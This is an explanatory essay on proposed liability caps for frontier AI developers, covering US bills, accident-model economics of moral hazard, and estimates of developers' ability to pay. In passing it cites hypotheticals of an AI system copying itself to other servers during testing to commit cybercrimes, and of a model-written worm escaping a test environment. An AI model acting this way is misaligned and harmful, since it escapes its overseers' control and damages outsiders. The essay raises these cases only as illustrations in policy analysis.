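# Liability caps for frontier AI: moral hazard, racing and the judgment-proof reply

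## What a liability cap is and what has been proposed for frontier AI

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a firm must pay for one event, however large the harm. The United States has had one for nuclear accidents since 1957, and California has capped the pain-and-suffering part of medical malpractice awards since 1975. A newer dispute is whether lawmakers should also cap the liability of frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The harms at issue are very large, such as those from a biological weapon that someone builds with a model's help, or from a cyberattack by AI agents, which are programs that act for long stretches without a human operating them.

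### What damages are for

In American law, the usual remedy for an injury caused by another party is a tort suit, in which the victim asks a civil court for compensation. Tort suits are also meant to deter harm. A developer deciding how long to test a model weighs the cost of delay, which it bears itself, against the harm a faulty model might do, most of which would fall on others. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. The prospect of damages gives the developer a financial reason to take those people's losses into account. If the damages equal the harm, and the developer expects to pay them, it has as much reason to prevent the harm as the victims would have.

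Under negligence, a firm must pay for harm only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it must pay whether or not it was careless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of researchers at an AI company who prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Under negligence, the owners of those machines must show that the company's containment fell short of what a reasonable developer would have done. Under strict liability, they need only show that the worm came from the company and did the damage.

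Negligence and strict liability also affect different decisions. A firm chooses its care level, meaning how carefully it acts, and its activity level, meaning how much of the risky activity it does. Negligence mostly affects care. Once a developer has done everything a court would demand, it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to release fewer models or withhold the most dangerous one. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. The usual objection is that this may keep useful models off the market, because the developer pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit.

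Under a negligence rule, a cap helps only developers that a court has found careless, since careful ones owe nothing anyway, whereas under strict liability it helps careful and careless developers alike.

### Caps, shields, safe harbors and limited liability

A liability cap limits how much a victim can recover but leaves the claim in place. A liability shield removes the claim for some class of harm, usually on conditions. Gun makers have had a shield since 2005, when Congress barred most suits over crimes committed with their products. A conditional cap is a cap or shield that applies only while a firm meets stated safety requirements; a safe harbor is one form of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes ordinary liability as the stick and conditional protection as the carrot, with firms receiving immunity from suits in exchange for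 measures such as outside audits and public disclosure.

A liability cap differs from corporate limited liability, which protects shareholders but leaves the company owing the whole sum. If an AI developer owes more than it owns, its investors lose only their shares, and its victims are not fully compensated. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and defenders of caps point out that any developer would become judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe. But a judgment-proof company must still pay out everything it has, while a statutory cap can stop the payments much earlier, when the firm is still rich. A developer can also limit its liability by contract, by getting its business customers to accept a low limit on what they may claim, but that limit doesn't bind bystanders, who never agreed to it.

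The American precedent for capping liability for a catastrophe is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress passed it because companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors, and insurers to cover them, without a limit on liability for a major accident. Each operator of a large reactor must buy the most private insurance available, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all such operators contribute to a shared second layer, up to a fixed sum per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Treasury provided this second layer under the original Act. The industry owes nothing beyond that total, and Congress decides whether the public will cover the rest. Victims can still sue other companies, such as the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's coverage pays the damages no matter who is at fault. After a serious release of radiation, the operator also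 gives up most of its legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence. A proposal to use Price-Anderson as a model for AI therefore includes these insurance and liability rules as well as a cap.

### The law at the end of 2026

No American statute appears to cap what a frontier developer would owe for a catastrophe. Congress had passed no general AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. California, New York and Illinois have statutes on catastrophic AI risk, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes these as dealing with transparency, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Some states limit punitive or pain-and-suffering awards in tort suits generally, and those limits would protect an AI developer like any other defendant.

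Ordinary tort law therefore governs, and it sets no upper limit on a developer's liability, though the amount courts actually impose may be much smaller. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. That leaves negligence, and norms of reasonable care in AI are still forming. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts seldom expand the list of "abnormally dangerous" activities that carry strict liability, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts also mostly do not treat software as a product, so plaintiffs cannot use the stricter parts of product law. Victims may also struggle to trace an injury back to a model. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large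 harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. This is the closest current law comes to a cap, and nobody can know the limit in advance.

Liability is less clear when an AI agent causes the harm. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for a program acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said an agent might do what would count as a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This gap matters more because the Trump administration is relying on lawsuits instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. That policy depends heavily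 on how large the lawsuits can be.

### Proposals that would limit liability

Few proposals in Congress would limit AI developers' liability. The clearest is the RISE Act of 2025, a U.S. Senate bill that would make developers immune from certain suits over errors that arise when a learned professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses an AI product in serving clients. The immunity would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation. This shield is meant for errors like a wrong diagnosis and has little to do with catastrophe. Two state bills, Illinois SB 3444 and California SB 813, would tie protection from suits to safety measures.

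### Proposals that would extend it

Most recent drafts would expand developers' liability rather than cap it. The furthest-reaching is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A model bill is a template for state legislatures and has no force until one of them adopts it. The ARCH Act would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm that met none of these thresholds would stay under the ordinary liability rules.

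Above those thresholds the bill is severe:

- A developer could not plead that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.
- All frontier developers who contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave that firm to recover shares from the rest.
- A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that let others run it, would answer for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.
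- Independent deployers, cloud providers, universities and end users would be exempt from liability under the Act, and contracts that make them cover a developer's bill would be void.

The text caps civil penalties in a suit by the state attorney general at $5 million per violation, except where critical infrastructure is involved, but it does not cap damages to victims. It also does not require developers to carry insurance. This seems odd because the accompanying summary, Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), starts from the premise that a single failure could do harm on a scale "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", and a developer might not be able to absorb such harm either.

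The Senate push of 30 September 2026 is narrower. At a subcommittee hearing that day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that agents are products and that their makers should pay for the damage when they build them recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). By the next day, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to the outline in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. For developers,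 this is close to a negligence standard with criminal penalties. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a pathogen.

The CLAIM Act, a House draft of 7 October, goes further on the standard of fault. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, the draft would impose strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. As federal law, it would apply nationwide, whereas the ARCH Act has to be adopted state by state.

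An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and so would restrict caps set by private contract.

### Safety bills that mostly leave liability alone

Other bills set safety duties and have little direct effect on damages. Congresswoman Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the largest, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. For three years, it would also preempt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, states that common-law remedies, including product liability claims, would survive.

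That assurance probably covers an ordinary negligence suit, but it is less clear that it covers a new state liability statute. Bullock notes that the draft exempts generally applicable laws, but he expects courts to look at what state laws do in practice and strike down those that mainly regulate development. The ARCH Act applies only to frontier developers and names development and training as the dangerous activity, so it looks vulnerable to such a ruling. A federal law of this kind could leave existing tort law in place but prevent states from tightening it until the three years are up.

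The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, keeps much of the same scheme. Its opening sections set out safety frameworks, annual audits and licensed private verifiers. Such duties could still change the outcome of lawsuits, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance does not normally clear a defendant unless the legislature has made it a defense. The Act's effect on state law is unsettled. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the Act in November to override only less stringent state AI laws, and Obernolte had not signed on.

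The reported contents of Anthropic's draft federal bill, which became public on 16 October, do not address liability. Its thresholds of more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, apply to the power to block a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that such harm was imminent. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses similar figures, and the ARCH Act has its own $1 billion threshold. These figures are all triggers, and none limits what anyone would pay.

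Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, effective January 2027, and are preparing legislation on company liability and other AI matters, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). If a federal bill includes a cap, it may well be in exchange for stricter liability.

Critics argue that a cap would leave the public to bear the worst losses and would reward developers, especially the largest, for moving faster and taking bigger risks. Defenders answer that no company could pay for a catastrophe anyway, and that a cap combined with insurance or mandatory safeguards could reduce risk more than liability too large to collect.

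## How a cap moves catastrophic losses onto the public

Critics base their case against caps on the economics of accidents in which whoever causes the damage cannot, or need not, pay for all of it. Summers, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), and Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), worked out the theory for people and firms whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage simply because it can lose no more than $100 million. A legal cap affects a firm's decisions in almost the same way as a shortage of assets, so the theory also applies to rich firms whose liability the law has limited.

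### The accident model

A firm decides how much to spend on safety each year, x. The more it spends, the lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe, p(x), though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A catastrophe does harm worth D dollars. The firm's effective exposure, K, is the most it can really lose in damages, which is either the legal cap or the amount it could pay, whichever is lower. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its expected costs chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

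x + p(x) · min(D, K)

The first term is the safety budget and the second is expected damages. The firm pays for all of the harm D up to the cap K and nothing beyond it, so its payment is min(D, K), the smaller of D and K.

Suppose first that K is at least as large as D. The firm keeps spending as long as another dollar on safety saves it more than a dollar in expected damages, and stops when the saving is exactly a dollar. If −p′(x) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the chance of catastrophe, the firm stops where

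−p′(x) · D = 1

This is also the best level of spending for society, because D includes everyone's losses. Once K falls below D, the firm stops where

−p′(x) · K = 1

Because K is smaller than D, a dollar spent on safety must reduce risk by more to be worth it to the firm. Only the earlier dollars reduce risk that much, so the firm stops spending sooner. Miceli and Segerson (2002) model the problem this way in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* and show that care rises with K until K reaches D. How steeply it rises depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes. If every extra million dollars removed the same percentage of the remaining risk, halving K would double the chance of catastrophe that the firm accepts. At a low enough K, the firm would spend nothing.

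There is one exception, for firms that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe. Such a firm would lose its remaining money to the victims anyway, so money it spends on safety beforehand is partly free. Miceli and Segerson, building on earlier work by Beard, show that a dollar of safety spending costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of a catastrophe when the firm spends x on safety, and that the firm may spend too much. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this matters little for rare catastrophes. At a 1% chance, the discount is one cent on the dollar. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) observe in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a legal cap stays the same however much the firm spends on safety, so a capped firm gets no discount.

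### A worked example

If a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $500 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. (These numbers are illustrative.) A safety program that cut the chance to 0.5% would halve the expected harm, so it would be worth up to $2.5 billion a year to society.

The program is worth much less to the firm. If the most the firm can lose is $100 billion, the program saves it 0.5% of that amount, or $0.5 billion a year. Under a $20 billion cap, which is a little above the total the nuclear industry would owe under Price-Anderson, the program saves the firm $0.1 billion a year.

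Now suppose the program costs $1.5 billion a year. Society would gain a net $1 billion a year from it. A firm that faced the full $500 billion would buy it, but a firm that could lose only $100 billion, or one with a $20 billion cap, would not.

So the cap does not affect whether a developer that could pay only $100 billion buys this program. But it would lead that developer to skip equally effective measures costing between $0.1 billion and $0.5 billion a year, which it would buy without the cap. How much a cap harms safety therefore depends on how much developers could pay without one.

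The program in this example makes a catastrophe less likely, but other measures reduce its harm, such as a reliable way to shut down runaway agents within hours. Suppose such a measure left the yearly chance at 1% but cut the harm to $250 billion. Society would again gain up to $2.5 billion a year. A firm that could lose at most $100 billion would gain nothing, because it would lose that amount either way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that when care affects only the size of the harm, a firm takes either full care or none. If the shutdown measure cost $1.5 billion a year, the firm would buy it only if K were above $400 billion, even though $250 billion would cover all the remaining harm. A cap is therefore especially damaging to safety work that limits how bad a catastrophe gets.

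### The externality and the moral hazard

A cap of K has two effects that people often confuse. Somebody else bears the loss above K, which is an externality, and the firm therefore takes less care, which is moral hazard.

To isolate the externality, suppose a regulator requires the firm with $100 billion at stake to run the safety program. Expected harm is $2.5 billion a year, of which the firm expects to pay $0.5 billion. The other $2 billion falls on victims, their insurers and any government that helps them. Here, the limit on what the firm pays changes who bears the loss but doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

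If the firm is free to choose, it drops the program. That saves it $1.5 billion but doubles the chance of a catastrophe, which raises expected harm to $5 billion a year. The public bears $4 billion of that. This fall in care is the moral hazard, and unlike the externality, it makes society as a whole poorer, by $1 billion a year. A $20 billion cap would then raise the public's share to $4.8 billion.

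The two effects need different remedies. A public compensation fund would help the victims but give the firm no reason to restore the program. Legally requiring the firm to run the program would restore the lost care, but $2 billion a year of expected harm would still go uncompensated. If firms could do nothing to alter the risk, a cap would still create an externality but no moral hazard.

### Whether to release the model at all

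A duty to run the safety program would not stop firms from doing too much of the risky activity. In Shavell's model, society gains from an activity only if its benefits exceed x + p(x) · D, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. A firm whose liability is capped at K goes ahead whenever its own benefits exceed x + p(x) · K.

In the example, the cheapest safe way to run the model costs society $4 billion a year, made up of $1.5 billion for the program and $2.5 billion in remaining expected harm. A firm with $100 billion at stake skips the program and expects to pay $1 billion a year in damages, so it will release any model that earns more than that before damages. A $20 billion cap lowers this threshold to $0.2 billion. Releasing a model that earns so little does more harm than good unless it also brings large benefits to other people.

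The accident model leaves out a firm's other losses in a catastrophe, such as lost customers. If the developer also expected to lose $50 billion of business, the safety program would be worth another $0.25 billion a year to it. Trout argues that this market pressure is stronger when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can refuse to buy an unsafe product, and that liability therefore matters more for harm to outsiders. One of his examples is an AI system that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The accident model fits such a case better than it fits a faulty product sold to a business that knows the risks.

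### Strict liability and negligence

The calculations so far assume strict liability. Under negligence, a limited K reduces care by less, at least in the simplest version of the theory. Suppose a court treats the $1.5 billion program as the standard of reasonable care.

Under strict liability, a firm that buys the program still pays whenever a catastrophe happens. The program cuts the firm's expected damages from 1% to 0.5% of K, which saves more than $1.5 billion only if K is above $300 billion.

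Under negligence, a firm that buys the program has met the standard and owes nothing, even if a catastrophe follows. Buying it therefore cuts the firm's expected damages from 1% of K to zero, which saves more than $1.5 billion if K is above $150 billion.

| Most the firm can lose (K) | Value of the program to the firm, strict liability | Value of the program to the firm, negligence | Does the firm buy it for $1.5 billion? |
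|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | Yes, under both rules |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Only under negligence |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | No |
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | No |

Summers and Shavell both found this advantage for negligence. Shavell's explanation is that a firm that takes proper care escapes liability entirely under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. However, the stronger incentive also means the firm would probably comply even if a court set the standard too high. With $500 billion at stake, it would pay up to $5 billion a year to meet the standard, twice what the program is worth to society.

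A negligence rule also leaves more of the harm uncompensated. With $200 billion at stake, the firm buys the program, and victims of the catastrophes that still happen recover nothing from the firm. Even without a cap, releasing the model would cost the firm only the $1.5 billion it spends on the program, compared with $4 billion for society.

The $150 billion threshold also assumes that a careless firm pays for any catastrophe that follows. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a defendant can often avoid paying by showing that the accident would have happened even if the defendant had been careful. In the example, half of all catastrophes would have happened anyway. If the firm pays only for the other half, buying the program saves it 0.5% of K, and the threshold rises to $300 billion, the same as under strict liability.

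Both rules are weaker still when harm is hard to trace to a model. Suppose victims of a catastrophe could prove which developer was responsible only half the time. Under strict liability, K would then have to exceed $600 billion before the firm bought the program. That is more than the harm, so the firm would not buy the program even if the legislature rejected a cap and left liability unlimited.

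A court also might not adopt the program as the standard. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law covers only failures to take well-established precautions. In AI safety, many of the most useful precautions are still research problems. If a program is too new for a court to demand it, a developer can skip it without being negligent, whatever K is. This seems to be the most serious weakness of negligence for frontier AI, and it means the comparison in the table probably makes negligence look more effective than it is.

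Where K is too low to make a firm meet the ideal standard, a court may do better with a lower one. Ganuza and Gómez (2008) show in *Realistic Standards* that lowering the required level of care can raise the care a firm actually takes. Suppose that a lighter program, costing $0.8 billion a year, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.7%. A firm with $100 billion at stake expects to pay $1 billion in damages if it does nothing. It would refuse the full $1.5 billion program, but if the court required only the lighter one, the firm would comply because doing so would save it $0.2 billion.

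The working paper *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (2004) gives an example in which the ideal standard of care works as long as the firm's assets exceed about 37% of the harm. Below that, the best standard falls as the firm's assets fall. By the same logic, a lower legal cap reduces how much care a court can usefully require of the developer. Under a $20 billion cap, a negligence rule could induce the developer to run a safety program only if the program cost less than $0.2 billion a year.

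### How much of the expected harm lies above the cap

In the example, every catastrophe causes $500 billion of harm, so 96% of the loss lies above a $20 billion cap. Real accidents vary in size, and the effect of a cap depends on how much of the total harm comes from the largest accidents.

The Pareto distribution is a common way to describe losses that include a few enormous cases. It has a smallest loss, m, and a tail index, a, which determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The chance that a loss exceeds some size s is (m/s)^a. With an index of 2, a loss is a quarter as likely to exceed 2s as to exceed s. With an index of 1.2, it is about 44% as likely, so huge losses are much more common.

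Provided a is above 1, the average loss is a · m/(a − 1). To find the average amount above a cap K, add up the chances of exceeding every size from K upward, which gives m^a · K^(1−a)/(a − 1). Dividing this by the average loss gives the share of expected harm that the cap leaves uncovered:

(1/a) · (m/K)^(a−1)

If losses start at $1 billion and the cap is $20 billion, an index of 2 puts 2.5% of expected losses above the cap. An index of 1.2 puts about 46% above it, although fewer than 3% of accidents are large enough to reach the cap. With an index of 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite, and no finite cap covers a meaningful share of it.

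When the index is 2, the developer still bears 97.5% of expected harm, so its reason to make accidents less frequent is almost as strong as with no cap. When it is 1.2, the developer bears only 54%. Even a $100 billion cap would then leave a third of expected harm above it. Whatever the index, the developer gets no financial return from a measure that reduces only the part of a loss above the cap. With a $20 billion cap, for example, it saves nothing by turning a $500 billion disaster into a $50 billion one.

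There are too few large AI accidents to estimate the index from data. Someone who expects AI accidents to resemble ordinary industrial ones, with many moderate losses and few extreme ones, can reasonably think a $20 billion cap would do little harm. The critics' argument is much stronger if the tail is heavier, as people worried about engineered pandemics or about agents that attack infrastructure in many places at once assume.

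### Weil's argument for full liability, and the benefits firms do not capture

Weil applies the accident model to AI most directly. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that when OpenAI sells a product, the price doesn't reflect the risk to people outside the sale. He thinks liability should make the developer treat other people's losses as its own. He wants a developer to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world". If releasing a model today carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want the developer to wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to inspect the model.

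He prefers liability to detailed safety rules partly because it doesn't require the government to know which precautions work. Developers have most of the expertise, and liability gives them a reason to use it. For the same reason, he rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability's main purpose is to compensate victims, and that its main purpose here should be to reduce catastrophic risk. He accepts that some harms would be too large to collect damages for, and proposes to address them through punitive damages for near misses.

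Weil also answers the usual objection that strict liability would keep useful models off the market. He argues that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, the developer should be willing to release it and customers should be willing to pay the higher price. This argument works for benefits that customers will pay for, but not for benefits to people who never buy the model, such as patients treated with a drug that another company developed from published results. Weil recognizes a similar problem with safety research, which he expects developers to underfund because much of its value goes to others, and he suggests prizes and subsidies for it.

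Suppose the model in the example brings $6 billion a year in total benefits, of which the developer keeps $3.5 billion. With the safety program, its full cost to society is $4 billion, so it should be released. Under unlimited strict liability, the developer bears the full $4 billion and withholds the model. Under a $20 billion cap, the developer releases it without the safety program, and society gains $1 billion a year after expected harm, so in this case even a low cap is better than full liability.

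A much higher cap would be better still. At $350 billion, the developer would buy the program, expect to pay $1.75 billion in damages, and come out $0.25 billion ahead, while society would gain $2 billion. The $20 billion cap would also lead developers to release models that should not be released. Suppose a model has $2 billion in total benefits, half of them kept by the developer. The developer would release it under the $20 billion cap, at a net cost to society of $3 billion a year, but not under the $350 billion cap.

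Uncaptured benefits are a valid argument against making developers pay for all losses, but they only weakly support a cap near $20 billion. A subsidy of a little over $0.5 billion a year would also get the $6 billion model released with the safety program, and it would leave victims' claims intact. Either policy requires estimating how much of a model's value goes to people who don't pay for it, which neither developers nor legislators can do reliably.

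## Whether a cap matters when developers could not pay anyway

Defenders of caps answer the accident model by arguing that a catastrophe would cost more than any developer owns, so bankruptcy already limits what the developer would pay. They conclude that a legal cap would take away nothing that victims could have collected and would give the developer no new reason to be careless.

That conclusion holds only for a cap at or above the sum the firm could pay. In the running example, the firm with $100 billion refuses the $1.5 billion program with or without a $20 billion cap, but the cap stops it from buying equally effective programs costing between $0.1 billion and $0.5 billion a year. More generally, if a measure lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by d, a cap of C stops a firm that could pay a larger sum M from buying the measure when its yearly price is between d · C and d · M. The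 reply therefore depends on how much more than the proposed cap developers could pay.

### Trout's case for a high cap

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI and insurance, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He proposes holding frontier developers strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap. He concedes that a cap appears to create moral hazard, but answers that a firm's solvency usually limits its liability anyway. In his view, lawmakers could improve on that limit by setting the cap well above what the firm could pay and requiring the firm to carry insurance.

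Suppose the firm with $100 billion faced a $200 billion cap and had to insure the other $100 billion, at a premium that fell as it became safer. The $1.5 billion program would then save it up to $1 billion a year instead of $0.5 billion, entirely because of the insurance. Trout thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, so on his view the cap helps indirectly by making the insurance affordable. His argument supports a cap as a way to get firms insured, but it doesn't support one far below what they could already pay.

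Trout also sees little point in a cap much above $200 billion, though he gives no calculation for that figure. He expects safety spending on rare disasters to respond weakly to extra liability, so a higher cap would mainly lead firms to do less of the risky activity. But even a small increase in safety spending may reduce the risk substantially. Suppose every extra $0.2 billion of yearly safety spending removed 63% of the remaining risk, starting from a 1% chance of the $500 billion catastrophe. A firm with $200 billion at stake would spend $0.46 billion a year and leave a 0.1% chance. With the full $500 billion at stake, it would spend $0.64 billion and leave a 0.04% chance. The extra $0.18 billion, a 40% increase, would prevent $0.3 billion of expected harm.

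Trout would be right if useful safety measures were so few and cheap that a firm with $200 billion at stake had already bought them all. In the running example, the firm has not bought the $1.5 billion program, because under strict liability the program pays for itself only if the firm has more than $300 billion at stake.

### How often a catastrophe would exceed a developer's means

Some disasters would cost more than any developer could pay. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and adds that someone might use an AI system to spread a more destructive virus. The public would bear nearly all of the loss from a disaster on that scale, whether liability was capped at $20 billion, capped at $200 billion or not capped at all.

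But a cap applies to every accident that costs more than the cap, and most of those would be far smaller than a pandemic. Under the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution used earlier, with a tail index of 1.2 and losses starting at $1 billion, only about one in seven accidents that cost more than $20 billion would also cost more than $100 billion. A developer with $100 billion could pay for the other six in full, but a $20 billion cap would excuse it from paying part of each.

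In that distribution, a third of all expected harm lies above $100 billion, where the firm could not pay anyway. Another 13% lies between $20 billion and $100 billion, where the firm could pay but the cap shifts the loss to its victims. Defenders of the cap who argue from pandemics overlook this 13%.

### Why bankruptcy and a cap have different effects

In a bankruptcy, a firm's owners and managers also lose more than the victims receive. Shareholders usually lose everything, including the company's future profits, and managers often lose control. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the company's votes through a single share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A bankruptcy could end that control, whereas a company that had paid $20 billion under a cap could carry on under the same people. A low cap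 therefore removes the threat of these further losses, which the simple accident model leaves out.

T. Randolph Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) identified a discount on safety spending for firms facing bankruptcy. The discount can even lead them to overspend. A capped firm does not get it, and this further difference might seem to save the defenders' case.

The size of this effect depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a firm starts with assets A and spends x on safety. If a catastrophe exceeds its means, it pays what is left, A − x. It therefore tries to minimize

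x + p(x) · (A − x)

and stops spending where

−p′(x) · (A − x) = 1 − p(x)

For society, the firm should ideally stop spending where −p′(x) · D = 1. Comparing this condition with the firm's own shows that the firm overspends only if its remaining assets are less than the harm D but more than (1 − p) · D. With a 50% chance of a $500 billion loss, that range is $250 billion to $500 billion. With a 1% chance, it is $495 billion to $500 billion, and a firm with less than $495 billion still spends too little.

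For the firm with $100 billion, Beard's discount on the $1.5 billion program is $7.5 million a year, but the program is about $1 billion too expensive for the firm. Trout adds that the discount applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes them smaller. Beard's result therefore matters mainly for small firms with frequent accidents, such as trucking companies.

### What the developers could pay at the end of 2026

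Market value, the figure most often quoted for AI companies, greatly overstates what victims could collect. It reflects expected future profits, which could disappear if a catastrophe drove away customers and prompted a government to shut the models down. Much of the remaining value is know-how, which Trout points out is hard to sell after a default. He adds that California's ban on non-compete clauses makes it easy for staff to leave for a rival.

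Share prices can also move sharply without any disaster. *SpaceX Aktienanalyse* (2026) reports that by 13 November 2026, SpaceX shares had fallen 39% from their June record and had lost about 13% of their value in two trading days after the midterm elections. A company can raise cash by selling new shares after an accident, but only if investors think it will be worth more than it owes. OpenAI had trouble raising money even in a normal autumn. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion.

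Cash is a better starting point, though other creditors have claims on it too.

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives almost exactly the same figure for the end of June. Anthropic's public share sale in November should bring in about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and a private sale to chip and cloud companies added $26 billion. The total is about $237 billion, before subtracting anything the company has spent since September.

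But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If it went bankrupt and broke those contracts, its suppliers could claim damages and would normally share the money with the victims in proportion to what each was owed. Victims owed $500 billion could get the whole $237 billion if the suppliers claimed nothing, but only about $85 billion if the suppliers claimed the full $895 billion. The amount would probably fall between the two, because suppliers could rent much of the capacity to someone else. Lawsuits also take years, while $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months.

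OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It has since raised another $15 billion and reported adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. Adding the new funding and subtracting the losses would leave roughly $67 billion. This estimate is crude because operating losses differ from cash spent, and OpenAI may have received part of an earlier $122 billion round after the $73 billion was reported.

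SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's second-quarter shareholder letter (2026) reported $100 billion in cash and securities. The company owed $29.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026), and has sold bonds since. Subtracting the first-quarter debt, but not the newer bonds, leaves about $70 billion. SpaceX also has a profitable satellite internet business that could keep earning money for creditors, if the courts let victims claim against assets outside the xAI unit.

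Trout put the net assets and yearly revenues of Google, Microsoft and Meta each in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Their data centers might sell for less after an AI disaster, but their search, advertising and office software businesses would probably keep making money. Meta was worth somewhat more than $1.5 trillion in November 2026, judging by a BBC comparison in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Meta was also trying to raise up to $95 billion from investors, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. This suggests that even the richest developers have plans for most of their cash.

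| Developer | Market value | Rough sum victims could recover | Part of it above a $20 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.1 trillion at the offer price | $85 billion to $237 billion | $65 billion to $217 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | up to about $67 billion | up to about $47 billion |
| xAI, through SpaceX | over $1.8 trillion | about $70 billion, plus the value of the other businesses | about $50 billion or more |
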